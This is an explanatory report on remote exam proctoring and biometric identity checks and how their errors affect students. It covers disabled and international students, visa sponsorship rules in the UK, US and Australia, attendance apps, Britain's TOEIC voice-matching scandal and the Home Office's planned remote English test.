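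Monitoring is also harder on students in shared housing. Kwapisz and colleagues cite a New York Times interview with a student who was looking after her younger siblings during the pandemic. The proctoring software flagged the children's noise, and the student felt that she didn't belong. Even if nothing is flagged, a student who shares a room has to persuade everyone else to stay out and keep quiet for the whole exam.

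A monitored exam also needs a working webcam and microphone, a steady internet connection and a computer that can run the exam and the monitoring software together. These requirements are harder to meet for students who can't afford newer equipment. In *Remote versus on-site proctored exam*, slow internet was the main technical problem before the exam, and some candidates had trouble during it when they opened several tabs at once. Proctorio records dropped connections as a possible irregularity, so a student with poor internet can lose time and be flagged for the same dropped connection.

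*Effect of remote online exam delivery on student experience and performance* reports that few students had technical or practical difficulties with remote exams during the pandemic. But when most students manage well, lecturers may not notice the few who can't. Lending a laptop would help a student who has an old computer, but not one who has a crowded flat or a weak connection. A quiet room on campus would help all three if they live close enough to use it.

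### Students who prefer remote exams

For some students, getting to an exam hall is harder than being on camera. Remote exams can help parents, people who live far from a test centre and students who are ill. One disabled student interviewed by Kwapisz and colleagues took a quiz from a hospital bed and was glad she could. *Effect of remote online exam delivery on student experience and performance* found that some students felt less anxious away from the exam hall, with no evidence of worse results.

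In 2020, 30 per cent of respondents to the survey by Balash and colleagues preferred online proctored exams and 56 per cent preferred traditional ones. Respondents to the 2026 survey by Hutchinson and colleagues were more favourable to online exams, but most of them were not students, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that students have changed their minds.

These are good reasons to offer remote exams, but they don't show that intensive monitoring is harmless. Students benefit mostly from not having to travel or sit in a hall. A student with chronic pain may want to avoid the journey but be unable to sit still in front of a webcam for three hours. If the university offers only a monitored exam at home, she avoids the journey but faces a different barrier.

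Anadolu University in Turkey lets its distance-learning students choose each semester between a supervised exam centre and an online exam. Aydemir (2026) studied 667 of these students, including 118 with a recognised disability, in *Online exams buffer the anxiety-procrastination-achievement pathway for distance learners with disabilities*. Among the disabled students, those who procrastinated more had lower grades, and this link was weaker for those who took exams online. There was no such difference among the other students.

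Aydemir suggests that online exams may spare some disabled students the travel, noise and time pressure that make anxiety worse. But students chose their exam type, so those who took exams online may have differed in other ways, such as having better equipment. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. Aydemir tested six possible effects of the exam setting, three in each group, and only this one was significant, with a p-value of 0.03. If the setting had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level.

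Anadolu checked students' identity when they logged in to online exams but did not monitor them continuously, so any benefit the disabled students got from taking exams online came without constant camera monitoring.

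## What more is at stake for international students?

A proctoring error can harm an international student more than a home student because a student visa depends on enrolment. Suppose proctoring software wrongly locks a home student and an international student out of the same final exam, and the university makes both repeat the year. The international student may also have to leave the country, give up her flat and job, and get a new visa before she can return.

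There seems to be no published case in which a face check or proctoring flag in a university exam led to a cancelled visa. The closest precedent is Britain's use of voice matching to cancel the visas of people accused of cheating in an English test. The sequence of steps from a failed university exam check to a lost visa is inferred from the rules, although the later steps do happen to students for other reasons.

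### From a failed check to a cancelled visa

A UK university needs a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to enrol students on visas. The licence makes the university a visa sponsor, which must monitor these students and report certain changes. People make the decisions at every step after the first.

| Step in the UK | Who decides | What could stop the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects a face or raises a flag | The software | Another attempt, or help from support staff |
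| The university records a missed exam or opens a misconduct case | Lecturers and exam staff | A look at the recording, or a prompt resit |
| The university suspends or withdraws the student | University staff or a panel | An appeal |
| The university stops sponsoring her and reports this | University staff | A decision to keep sponsoring her |
| The Home Office cancels her permission to stay | A Home Office caseworker | A corrected report, or the caseworker's discretion |

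UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI), the part of the Home Office that handles visas, sets out universities' reporting duties in its *Student Sponsor Guidance Document 2* (2026), which took effect in April. A university must report a student, usually within 10 working days, if she doesn't enrol, if it withdraws her from her course, or if it stops sponsoring her because she no longer takes part in her studies. The list of reportable events does not include a failed face check, a flag or a single missed exam. Sitting exams is one way a degree student can show that she is taking part, but the university decides how much participation is enough and can excuse an absence without telling UKVI.

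UKVI expects universities to treat concerns about the conduct of sponsored students consistently with those about other students, but the same penalty can have more serious consequences for a sponsored student. Suppose a panel wrongly finds two students guilty of cheating, and one of them is on a student visa. If the panel gives both a mark of zero, neither has to leave the country for that reason alone. If it expels both, the university must report the student on the visa to UKVI.

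A long wait for a resit can be almost as bad as an expulsion. A university may keep sponsoring a student who defers her studies for up to 60 days, not counting vacations. It may sponsor her through a longer deferral only in exceptional circumstances, such as serious illness, and only if she can still finish her course before her visa expires. If a student can't get into her January exam and the university suspends her studies until the following January, it will normally have to stop sponsoring her. UKVI's examples of exceptional circumstances don't include software that fails to recognise a face, so the university would have to argue that this qualifies. A resit within a few weeks would avoid the problem.

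Official accounts conflict on what happens to the visa next. UKVI tells universities that if they stop sponsoring a student who has deferred, her permission to stay "is no longer valid". But the University of Cambridge tells students in *Visa cancellation* that the visa remains valid while UKVI reviews the university's report. The Home Office's instructions for caseworkers, *Suitability* (2025), support Cambridge's version. They allow but do not require caseworkers to cancel permission after a sponsor withdraws, and they put the burden of proof on the Home Office. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration cases, has also described as discretionary a related power to cancel the permission of people who break its conditions.

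This discretion may not help much if the original error was in an exam. Caseworkers should normally give the student a chance to respond, but the Home Office expects them to decide most cases on the information they already have, such as the sponsor's notice. They have to establish that the sponsorship ended and consider why, which is different from reviewing an exam recording to decide whether the student cheated. The Home Office's *Cancellation and curtailment of permission* notes one stronger protection, from a 2019 Court of Appeal ruling. In certain cases of alleged false representations, the Home Office must let the person answer the allegation before it cancels their permission.

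How long she can stay depends partly on whether she seems to be at fault. If she isn't, the caseworker should normally give her 60 days to find a new sponsor. Otherwise, the cancellation can take effect immediately. A student whose university has wrongly found her guilty of cheating will seem to be at fault, so she could lose those 60 days as well. If her partner or children are in the UK as her dependants, the caseworker will normally cancel their permission on the same date.

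She may also be unable to go home while she waits. Loughborough University's *Visa Cancellation* warns students in this position that UKVI may cancel their visa while they are abroad, or that a border officer may cancel it when they try to return.

A student can lose her immigration permission within weeks of learning that her university has stopped sponsoring her. In a case before the Upper Tribunal, a student had failed to enrol at the University of Central Lancashire on 22 January 2024. The university told her on 22 April that it had stopped sponsoring her and had notified the Home Office, which cancelled her permission 23 days later, on 15 May. Many university appeals take longer than that, so an appeal that begins only after the report may come too late.

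Universities must tell UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI) if anything they have reported is wrong. In UKVI's example, a university reports a student for not enrolling and then discovers that she did. If the university withdraws the report in time, UKVI cancels the shortening of her visa. But the university first has to accept that it made a mistake, which is easier with a clerical error than with a disputed face match.

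It is not known how often students lose their visas this way. When The Mancunion, the Manchester student newspaper, asked how many had lost them because of poor attendance, the Home Office replied that it did not hold the figures in a form it could readily report (*Spot checks on international students attendance set to be introduced*).

### Reporting rules in the United States and Australia

Under federal regulations as they stood in 2025, an official at an American university must report within 21 days, through a federal database called SEVIS, if an international student fails to maintain her immigration status or complete her programme. Universities also report each term whether students have registered. A degree student maintains her status mainly by taking a full course load, so missing one exam does not end it. She can lose it if she is suspended or drops below a full load without the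 official's approval.

A student who loses her status through such a violation gets no grace period to leave the United States, whereas one who withdraws with the official's approval gets 15 days. A student who has lost her status can ask the immigration authorities to reinstate her, normally within five months of losing it. One ground for reinstatement is that the violation resulted from circumstances beyond her control. A software failure might qualify, but she would need evidence that the proctoring company or the university probably holds.

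Under Australia's National Code of 2018, a university that intends to report a student for unsatisfactory progress or attendance must first warn her in writing and give her 20 working days to appeal. If she appeals, the university cannot report her until the appeal is over and she has lost. A university that wants to suspend or expel a student for misconduct must also let her use its internal appeal process first, unless somebody's wellbeing is at risk. After a university reports a student, an immigration official decides whether to cancel her visa.

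A student with good grounds to dispute a face match is therefore better protected in Australia, where she can do so while she still has her place. In the UK, the 10 days start when the university learns of the issue. Her protection there depends largely on whether the university treats a withdrawal as final before or after she has appealed.

### What visa sponsors must show

The Home Office also assesses each sponsoring university once a year on three measures, and the minimum standards are rising, according to UK Visas and Immigration's *Student sponsor compliance* (2026).

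| Measure | Before June 2026 | From June 2026 | From June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications refused | under 10% | under 5% | under 5% |
| Students with visas who enrol | at least 90% | at least 95% | at least 95% |
| Enrolled students who complete the course | at least 85% | at least 85% | at least 90% |

None of these figures measures attendance, but universities monitor it partly because a student who stops coming to class may be about to drop out. If 200 sponsored students are due to finish in a given year, a university can currently meet the minimum completion rate with up to 30 dropouts, but from June 2027 the limit will be 20. Jisc's *Attendance monitoring*, a page advertising an electronic register for universities, cites the 90 per cent minimum as a reason to buy the register.

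Universities also have separate duties to monitor students. UK Visas and Immigration requires courses below degree level to include at least 15 hours of classroom study a week. If a student on one of these courses attends less than 85 per cent of her classes in a month, the university must find out why. If she attends less than 70 per cent for three months in a row, it normally has to stop sponsoring her. Degree courses have no fixed percentage. The university writes its own policy, which it must apply consistently to its international students, and has to step in before a student has been inactive for more than 60 days. She then normally has 60 days to resume her studies before the university must stop sponsoring her.

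Universities choose whether to use biometric attendance checks, because UKVI lets them keep records electronically or by hand. A lecturer could use a paper register instead.

Under the new system, a sponsor that misses one of the minimums gets a red rating and an action plan lasting at least a year. UKVI also cuts the number of students the university may sponsor to at least 10 per cent below the number it sponsored the year before. UKVI will normally treat a second red rating in the next five assessments, or missing two minimums at once, as a serious breach for which the university can lose its licence.

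Students can then be harmed because other students dropped out. On 3 December 2026, the Home Office revoked Buckinghamshire New University's licence for missing the minimum course completion rate (Kennedy, 2026, *UK Home Office revokes Buckinghamshire New University’s student sponsor licence*). A quarter of its international students had not finished their degrees (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Bucks New University loses licence to sponsor student visas*). When the Bloomsbury Institute lost its licence in August, it could continue teaching its existing overseas students for a short period, but some faced having to transfer or leave the country (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Bloomsbury Institute loses right to sponsor student visas*).

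The Home Office argues that it needs the stricter rules because some people use student visas to work illegally or claim asylum. Its *Universities face ban on international students over visa abuse* (2026) reports that students made the most asylum claims among people who had come on work, study or tourist visas, and treats high dropout rates as a possible sign of illegal work. In the same announcement, the president of Universities UK, which represents universities, supported protecting the visa system but asked for stable policy, transparent visa decisions and real-time data.

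Borkowska and Bhangal (2026) argue in *Reframing compliance from institutional burden to student protection* that careful checks also benefit students, while Lock and Strong (2026) argue in *Protecting the metric, damaging the mission* that the measures unintentionally undermine sustainable recruitment and quality. Official statistics give some support to the second view. In *Why do people come to the UK?* (2026), the Home Office acknowledges that the greater responsibility on universities, together with its own credibility checks, has led some universities to sponsor fewer students from certain countries. In the year to September 2026, student visas fell by 72 per cent for Pakistanis and 34 per cent for Nigerians, compared with 23 per cent overall. Kennedy (2026) reports in *Tighter compliance not tactic to manage international student numbers* that the Home Office denies having a blanket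 policy of using compliance rules to manage student numbers.

The completion minimum can help a student who is already enrolled. If the university withdraws her and she stays in the UK without a new sponsor or another kind of visa, she counts as a dropout, which gives the university a reason to offer her a resit. But she doesn't count if she leaves the country, so once the university has withdrawn her, its figures are better if she goes home.

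### Fingerprint readers, apps and check-in desks

UK universities have used very different tools to monitor attendance. Only the oldest of these four is biometric.

| University | Method | Who had to use it | Biometric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunderland, London campus (2013) | Handheld fingerprint reader | Students at the campus | Yes |
| Manchester (2023) | Check-in desks and QR codes | Students on visas | No |
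| Sheffield (2024) | Phone app with location and a one-time code | All students | No |
| Glasgow (2025) | Phone app, or an online form for research students | Students on visas | No |

At Sunderland's London campus, the system replaced paper registers and spreadsheets. It also copied data from students' passports and visas, according to Biometric Update's *Human Recognition Systems announces University of Sunderland deployment*. The article gives no error rates and relies mostly on the supplier, which promoted the system as a way to meet visa rules.

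Manchester set up its check-in desks after a cyberattack disabled its online attendance system. The PIE News reported that students on visas had to check in at a desk twice a week and also register online during classes. According to The Mancunion, by 6 November 2023 the university had spent £13,783 running nine check-in sites and had hired 14 new staff for them.

Sheffield's app uses the phone's location and a code that the lecturer displays. Glasgow asks taught students on visas to check in with the SafeZone app at least once a week during term. Research students record a meeting with their supervisor at least once a month, and the supervisor must approve the record, according to the University of Glasgow's *Our processes for attendance and engagement monitoring*.

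A fingerprint reader, unlike the apps, makes it hard for a friend to check in for an absent student. But it requires the university to collect biometric data, and it can fail to recognise a student's fingerprint. Any of these tools can mark a student absent when she is in the room.

An occasional error of this kind shouldn't lead to anyone losing a visa. If an app failed to register 5 per cent of check-ins at random, a student on a foundation course who attended 90 per cent of her classes would still have a recorded attendance of about 86 per cent. But one who attended 73 per cent would drop to about 69 per cent, just below UKVI's minimum. Persistent faults are more dangerous because a student whose phone never works in one building will be recorded as missing the same class every week. Glasgow's weekly minimum reduces the risk, since a student with several classes a week has several chances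 to check in.

### What students and staff object to

Students at Manchester objected both to the risk to their visas and to being singled out. One told The Mancunion that the checks could endanger his visa even though he was studying as he should. Another sometimes photographed himself in lectures in case he had to prove he was there. Others said the checks made them feel unwanted. The newspaper interviewed only a few students, so its reporting doesn't show how many felt this way.

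A lecturer at Manchester gave better evidence that the stakes affect how students behave. Before the cyberattack, all students had to register their attendance online, but only international students contacted her when they missed a check-in.

At a meeting of the university's branch of the University and College Union, which represents academic staff, 95 per cent of those present voted for a motion against the monitoring. The branch argued that treating students differently because of their nationality might be unlawful race discrimination. A member told The PIE News that displaying a QR code only for students on visas showed the whole class who those students were. The university replied that the checks were temporary and followed government guidelines, and that it needed to comply with visa rules to keep welcoming international students. It planned to replace the checks in September 2024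 with a system for all students.

A university that monitors everyone avoids singling out visa holders in class, but a missed check-in still has different consequences for them. The university also collects data about home students, whom UKVI does not require it to monitor. At Sheffield, where the app covered everyone, international students were still afraid. *University attendance monitoring apps spark controversy amid surveillance and deportation fears* (Takver, 2024) describes students who couldn't check in because the phone signal was weak, the codes didn't work or the lecturer forgot to display one. A students' union officer said some spent 15 minutes of a class asking the lecturer for help.

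Sheffield replied that the app made recording attendance faster and more consistent, and that lecturers could check students in by hand. Universities also say that such apps help them find struggling students. All the teachers and students Takver interviewed agreed that some record of attendance was useful. Most preferred card readers in classrooms, which wouldn't depend on a phone or send its location to an outside company.

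The location data caused the most distrust. If a student sets the phone to share its location at all times, the app's supplier can record where she goes all day. Sheffield told staff that it would use the data only to verify check-ins. Annapurna Menon, a lecturer there, wanted to know whether it would refuse a Home Office request for them, and said she had received no assurance. Her question is reasonable because sponsors must comply with the Home Office's requests for information, including some about immigration offenders. Data protection law may limit what the university can hand over, but the Home Office can't ask for a location history that the university never collected.

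### Exams taken from another country

An international student who studies online from her own country has no student visa to lose, but identity checks and proctoring may work less well for her. There is very little direct evidence about this, and none of the studies of proctoring in university exams described above seems to report results for international students separately. The closest evidence is the Duolingo experiment, in which proctors upheld more fake alerts about Chinese candidates than about Western ones, but those candidates were taking an English test. Most of the problems below are therefore inferred from how the systems work.

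Identity documents could cause trouble before the exam starts. A Vietnamese passport puts the family name first, while the university's records may put it last. Many Indonesians have only one name, so they may have to repeat it or invent a surname on forms that require one. A passport's machine-readable lines use only unaccented Latin letters and cut off very long names. If software or a proctor requires the document to match the student record exactly, a student can fail the check even if her face matches.

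Some students may not have their passport because, for example, they have sent it to an embassy with a visa application. Their national identity card may be in a script the proctor can't read. A lecturer who knows the student could confirm their identity in a minute, but a proctor on another continent can only compare the face and the ID on the screen.

Time zones can make both the exam and the face check harder. In winter, a three-hour exam that starts at 9 a.m. in New York runs from 10 p.m. to 1 a.m. in Beijing. A student there will be tired and probably sitting under a lamp. If she took her reference image in daylight, the difference in lighting makes a false non-match more likely. University staff in New York may be available to help her at that hour, but they may be asleep if the exam is set for daytime in Beijing.

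Some students can't reach the proctoring service at all. China blocks many foreign websites, and exam software may flag a student there who uses a virtual private network to get around the block, because her connection seems to come from another country. Sanctions can also block access. In January 2014 Coursera, an American company that offers online courses, shut out students in Cuba, Iran and Sudan because of US sanctions. A proctoring company subject to the same law could face the same problem.

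Slow or unreliable internet also affects home students, and there are no good figures on whether it is more common among students abroad. Exam data, including those in the Louisville study, often leave out the students with the worst connections, such as a student in rural Nepal who gets cut off before the identity check.

A student on a UK visa who flies home a month early to take online exams in a quiet family house could face immigration problems even if the exams go smoothly. Sheffield Hallam University's *Section 6*, its rules for sponsored students, warns that anyone who leaves the UK without permission or the right form risks losing sponsorship. The university must also tell UKVI if a student studies elsewhere, for example outside the UK, for 10 working days or more.

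Recordings made abroad may end up in a country whose law the student doesn't know, and she may not know whom to ask for a copy. They can also be more dangerous in some places than in others, because a room scan might show a banned book or a same-sex partner. One of the Sheffield students, a gay man from the Middle East, asked Takver not to print his real name because he feared discrimination in his home country. He was talking about an attendance app, but a leaked exam video could reveal much more than his attendance.

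Language can make it harder to clear up a false flag. A student who whispers a translation of a question in Tamil may trigger a flag for speech, and a reviewer who doesn't know Tamil can't tell whether she is translating or asking somebody for the answer. Transcription software might turn her words into meaningless English. If the university then accuses her of cheating, she has to understand its rules, answer in writing before a deadline and perhaps attend a hearing, all in her second language. An interpreter could help at the hearing, but she may need help earlier, to understand that the first email is an accusation.

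## What happened when Britain used voice matching to cancel student visas, and how are English tests checked now?

In 2014 the Home Office began cancelling thousands of people's visas because voice matching suggested that someone else had taken their English test. Cheating was widespread, but the Home Office could not check the matches itself, and many of the people it accused had no practical way to contest them before having to leave the country.

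### Cheating at the test centres

The Home Office began requiring an approved English test for most student visas in April 2011. One of the approved tests was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), run by the American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS). In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed organised cheating at TOEIC centres in the UK. Paid stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates, and staff read out the answers to the multiple-choice questions.

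The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, published the most detailed official account, *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019). By May 2019, 31 people from six organised crime groups had stood trial. The courts had convicted 25 of them and sent 21 to prison for a total of 70 years.

All of this happened in supervised test centres, where checking passports doesn't prevent fraud if the person checking them is part of it.

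### How ETS looked for stand-ins

A stand-in who takes the speaking test for 20 candidates leaves 20 recordings of the same voice under different names. ETS used voice matching to look for these repeated voices. Voice matching scores how similar two recordings are, much as face matching does with pictures. Background noise, a poor microphone or a short recording can distort the score.

The dangerous error in the TOEIC case was a false match, whereas in the exams described above, a student gets into trouble when the software fails to match her with her own picture. An honest TOEIC candidate whose voice seemed to match a stranger's looked like a cheat. The risk of a false match grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose 200 honest people take a test at the same centre, and the software compares each recording with the other 199. If it wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of pairs and the errors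 are independent, about 36 of the 200 will match at least one stranger.

ETS had never used voice matching on TOEIC before, and it did not run a pilot or use a control group. A control group, such as recordings from candidates known to be honest, would have shown how often the software wrongly matched them. ETS ran the software on the 66,471 tests taken in the UK and abroad between 2011 and 2014, and it flagged 58,464 of them, or 88 per cent, as possible cheating.

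Two trained listeners in the United States then checked each case separately. They confirmed 33,735 of the software's results and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729. Finally, ETS looked at the overall pattern at each test centre and reclassified some results to fit it. The table shows how ETS classified the UK tests.

| ETS's verdict | UK tests | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 (58%) | ETS saw clear evidence of cheating |
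| Questionable | 22,476 (39%) | ETS lacked confidence in the result, for example because many others from the same centre were invalid |
| Released | 2,222 (4%) | ETS accepted the result |

The last step was risky for honest candidates at corrupt centres, because other people's cheating could count against them. The Home Office could not tell the National Audit Office how many results ETS had reclassified. ETS's lists contained 462 more invalid tests than its listeners had confirmed.

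### What the Home Office did with the lists

The Home Office first had to find the people on ETS's lists in its own records. By February 2016 it had found about 51,000 possible matches. Further casework reduced these to about 42,000, of which the Home Office confirmed only 16,000. In at least one systematic error, the lists described about 6,000 people as UK nationals. The Home Office didn't know why, but suggested that candidates may have given the wrong nationality, test centres may have faked results or a computer may have filled in "UK" when the field was blank.

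The Home Office wrote to everyone with an invalid test, telling them their visa had expired and they had to leave immediately. People with questionable results could stay until their visas ran out, but had to take a new test and attend an interview to get an extension. The Home Office invited 1,400 people who had already applied for extensions to retake the test, and only about 350 accepted. Some of the others may have known they would fail, but some may have already left or given up.

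There is no reliable count of cancelled visas. Home Office figures from February 2017 show more than 35,000 cases linked to ETS in which the department had cancelled or shortened a visa or decided to remove someone. The National Audit Office counted 25,115 people who had faced some action by March 2019, but warned that this figure was only indicative. One person could have received several decisions, which may explain part of the difference.

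By the end of March 2019, at least 11,356 people who had taken TOEIC tests had left the UK. The Home Office had forcibly removed 2,468, border officers had refused entry to 391, and 7,206 had left voluntarily. Some may have left for reasons unrelated to the test. The true number could be higher, though, because the count includes only people whom the Home Office had confidently matched to an invalid or questionable result.

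The Home Office also revoked the sponsor licences of 75 colleges and one university, so even students there who had never taken TOEIC had to find a new sponsor. The Home Office wrote to 4,795 students who needed help and set up a website listing courses with vacancies, but only 837 used it between November 2014 and January 2015.

### The estimate of fewer than 1 per cent

For two years, the Home Office cancelled visas without asking an independent expert how reliable the voice matching was. The first expert to give an opinion, in 2015, was working for the National Union of Students (NUS) and estimated that the software could have been wrong in up to 20 per cent of cases and the human listeners in up to 30 per cent.

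In 2016 the Home Office commissioned its own expert, who concluded that far fewer than 1 per cent of the people identified as cheats were innocent. One per cent would be about 350 cases. He had more information than the NUS's expert, but he still had to make several assumptions. He assumed that the 2 per cent error rate ETS had found in a pilot with TOEFL, another of its English tests, also applied to TOEIC. He also reasoned that the listeners had probably removed most of the errors, because they had rejected 42 per cent of the software's results.

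The 42 per cent can also be used to argue against him. If the listeners were right to doubt that many results, the software was wrong much more than 2 per cent of the time. If the software was as accurate as he assumed, the listeners doubted thousands of correct matches, either because they weren't very good at recognising voices or because they were being cautious, which would have protected honest candidates. But the expert didn't know how accurate the listeners were, or even which software ETS had used.

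Having two listeners helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly matches 2,000 honest candidates, each listener wrongly confirms 30 per cent of these matches, and a test counts as invalid only if both confirm the match. Then 180 honest candidates will still be on the list if the listeners' errors are independent, and 600 if they always make the same errors. People who hear two similar voices through the same bad microphone will probably make some of the same errors. They may also be more inclined to hear a match if they know the software found one. Duolingo's proctors were influenced in this way when they upheld half of the fake alerts in the experiment described above.

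The estimate also did not account for the chance that a recording was attributed to the wrong candidate. Even perfect voice matching can only show that two files contain the same voice. To conclude that a particular student cheated, ETS also had to know that the file came from her test, and that nobody had swapped or mislabelled it on its way from a test centre that criminals might have run. In July 2016, experts for both sides said they could not be completely confident in ETS's records, because the audio files no longer had their original time, date and location stamps. The missing stamps make a mix-up difficult to rule out for any one student, but they don't show that one happened, and in 2018 ETS's evidence about the security of its data formed part of a case that led to criminal convictions.

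The test scores strongly suggest that most of the invalid results were fraudulent. About 92 per cent of the invalid results were at the level of a fluent English speaker, as one would expect if good speakers were taking the test for other people. The scores of candidates ETS cleared followed the normal pattern for such tests.

However, some scores don't fit this explanation. In 100 of the invalid speaking tests, the score was below the level required to study in the UK, an unlikely result for a paid stand-in. Among all candidates, 5,900 scored below that level in the multiple-choice reading test and 3,500 in the listening test, so it seems nobody had given them the answers. Yet ETS cleared only about 2,200 people in total. Only 93 of them had the highest level of fluency, fewer than one would expect from similar tests. Students who spoke excellent English may therefore have been especially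 likely to be mistaken for stand-ins.

The National Audit Office concluded that large-scale cheating had probably taken place but that its exact extent was hard to determine. It found no evidence that the Home Office had considered whether ETS had misclassified people.

### What a successful appeal shows

By March 2019 the First-tier Tribunal, where immigration appeals start, had heard about 12,500 appeals involving people with invalid or questionable results. These people had won about 3,600 and the Home Office about 5,600, so they won roughly 40 per cent of the appeals with a recorded winner. This doesn't mean that 40 per cent were innocent.

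Most people could not appeal directly against the finding that they had cheated. They had to argue that removing them from Britain would breach their human rights, such as the right to family life. Even somebody who had cheated could win with this argument. In a sample of 28 appeals from May 2018, almost everyone with a British child or spouse won, while people without British relatives usually lost.

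The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost, up to September 2016, to find out why. In 17 per cent of these, or about 65 cases, the person had proved their innocence. In another 57 per cent, the Home Office had failed to prove that the person cheated. The rest succeeded for other reasons.

These figures cannot confirm or refute the estimate of at most 350 errors. People with invalid results had won 2,664 appeals by March 2019. If 17 per cent of those appeals were won by proving innocence, that would be about 450. But the share who proved their innocence probably fell over time, as more of the accused started families and won on human rights grounds. The calculation also leaves out innocent people who lost their appeals or went home without appealing.

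A lost appeal doesn't prove that a student cheated. In March 2016 the courts decided that the Home Office's evidence was "narrowly" sufficient to require accused students to answer it. It was hard for students to prove, years later, that they had taken a speaking test themselves, and the outcome could depend on how convincing they were as witnesses.

The courts later became more confident in the evidence. In the 2022 case DK and RK, the Upper Tribunal called it "amply sufficient" to require an answer from anyone whose test ETS had attributed to a stand-in.

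### How a false match could lead to removal

If ETS wrongly matched a student's voice, an independent check of the recording or a prompt hearing might have corrected the error before the student was removed. Home Office officials visited ETS in June 2014 and listened to some recordings, but the department could not check ETS's classifications directly. Neither expert had access to many of the recordings.

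A student who obtained the recording could still struggle to prove her case. If the voice was not hers, either a stand-in had taken her test or somebody had attached her name to the wrong file, and she would have trouble showing which without the original time and location stamps.

Whether a student could appeal depended partly on when they had applied to the Home Office. Under the Immigration Act 2014, which came into force for foreign students in April 2015, only those who had applied before 20 October 2014 kept the old right of appeal. Others could apply for judicial review, in which a court mainly examines whether a decision was lawful, or bring a separate human rights claim.

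Some people could appeal only after leaving the UK. In July 2015 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was adequate. In December 2017 the courts reversed this position and required appeals to include oral testimony, because people accused of dishonesty need a chance to give evidence in person. By then, some of them had spent years abroad and had been unable to get the legal help they needed for a British court. Another ruling, in December 2016, found that the Home Office had deprived candidates of a right of appeal by withdrawing their visas through their colleges.

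Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said the government should have taken an "equally vigorous approach to protecting those who did not cheat". In September 2019, in a summary published on WiredGov as *English language tests* (2019), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee blamed a "flawed reaction" by the Home Office for harming more than 50,000 overseas students it had accused of cheating. This exceeds the number of invalid tests, so it probably includes people with questionable results. The response had cost the Home Office an estimated £21 million, and it recovered £1.6 million from ETS's subsidiary.

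### Identity checks in today's English tests

The Home Office still relies on outside companies for English tests. According to Govdiff's *Applications that require an English language test* (2025), a copy of official guidance, an applicant who needs a Secure English Language Test (SELT) must take it with a listed provider at an approved location, so a test taken at home does not qualify. The providers include Pearson, LanguageCert and the consortium behind the IELTS test.

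Universities can set their own English requirements for admission, and many accept tests taken at home. This gives applicants more choice but can also confuse them. The UK Council for International Student Affairs has asked universities to be clearer about which tests they accept, according to Times Higher Education's *English test options ‘confusing’ international students* (2026).

IELTS prints the photograph taken at the test centre on the result form, so a university can compare it with the student who arrives to enrol. Some testing companies have also used fingerprints or palm vein scans, which make it harder for someone else to take the candidate's place after a break. Voice matching can compare the speaking test with other recordings, as in the TOEIC case, or with an earlier recording of the same candidate. The second use, called one-to-one verification, makes far fewer comparisons,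 but a cold or a different microphone could make a genuine candidate fail.

In a home test, the identity check works much as it does in a remote university exam. Duolingo's proctors review the recording afterwards, so a candidate can finish the test normally and only later find out that the company won't certify her result. A forged passport is also harder to spot over a webcam, because the proctor can't feel the paper or put the document in a scanner. Reading the passport's electronic chip with a phone solves much of this problem, if the candidate has a passport with a chip and a suitable phone.

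If a testing company suspects that somebody else took the test, it can withhold the score or cancel it later. A late cancellation can be much worse for the candidate, who may already have a university place or a visa. The usual right to have a result reviewed may not help, because the candidate needs someone to review the identity evidence. An IELTS "enquiry on results", for example, is a request for another examiner to mark the test again. Duolingo has a separate appeal for candidates whose results it refuses to certify.

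The public has no good figures on how often impersonation happens. When an MP asked about stand-ins at IELTS centres overseas, the Home Office replied that it held no numbers because it oversees only the centres approved for SELTs, not the wider IELTS network (Tapp, *English Language*, 2025). Test providers accept that people should be responsible for the decisions. *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* (Martin, 2026) reports that speakers at an admissions event organised by Pearson said universities should ask why a test uses AI and expect openness about how it works.

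### The Home Office's plan for a remote test

The Home Office wants to replace the current Secure English Language Tests (SELTs) with a test of its own, the Home Office English Language Test (HOELT). In its tender notice (Home Office, 2026), the department asks for a "fully remote" service that candidates can use anywhere, as long as the conditions are secure. It would use test centres only in countries where legal or technical problems make remote testing impossible. The contract is worth an estimated £816 million including VAT and could last eight years.

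The Home Office had planned to choose a supplier by 16 November 2026 and start the contract on 1 December, but in late November it still had not chosen one. On 25 November a minister, Lord Collins, told the House of Lords that officials were examining how the bidders would verify candidates' identities remotely, and there was no award notice the next day, according to the exam preparation company PrepEx (*Who will win the £816 million HOELT contract?*, 2026). The Home Office must wait eight days between announcing its choice and signing, so it could not have met the planned start date.

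Candidates cannot book the test yet. In January Mike Tapp, then a Home Office minister, expected it to launch in late 2027 or early 2028 and to be one of the first mainly remote language tests for any government (Tapp, *Visas*, 2026). The plan includes up to 15 months of operational, security and technical testing before launch, so even if the contract is signed in December 2026, testing could last until March 2028.

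The test may affect fewer students than its size suggests, because the Home Office designed it mainly for work visas and did not intend to make it compulsory for study visas, according to The PIE News' *UK Home Office sets out timeline for SELT overhaul*. Universities would still choose which tests they accept. But some students need a SELT now, and the Home Office has not said when it will stop accepting the current tests.

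Ministers acknowledge that impersonation is a main risk of remote tests (Hanson, *Immigration*, 2026). They have promised two-stage identity verification, monitoring during the test, annual independent audits and "mystery shopping", in which undercover candidates try to cheat (Hanson, *Home Office*, 2026). They also want AI-assisted monitoring (Tapp, *English Language*, April 2026). Undercover candidates can help measure how many cheats get through, but to avoid repeating ETS's mistake, the Home Office would also have to measure how many honest candidates the system flags. In their published answers about these safeguards, ministers don't explain how someone who wrongly fails an identity check could appeal.

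The tender gives identity verification, integrity and security 4 per cent of the total score each, and price 40 per cent. These weights understate the importance of security, because bidders must also reach a minimum standard on critical questions. But among bidders that meet that standard, a cheaper service could still beat one with somewhat better identity checks.

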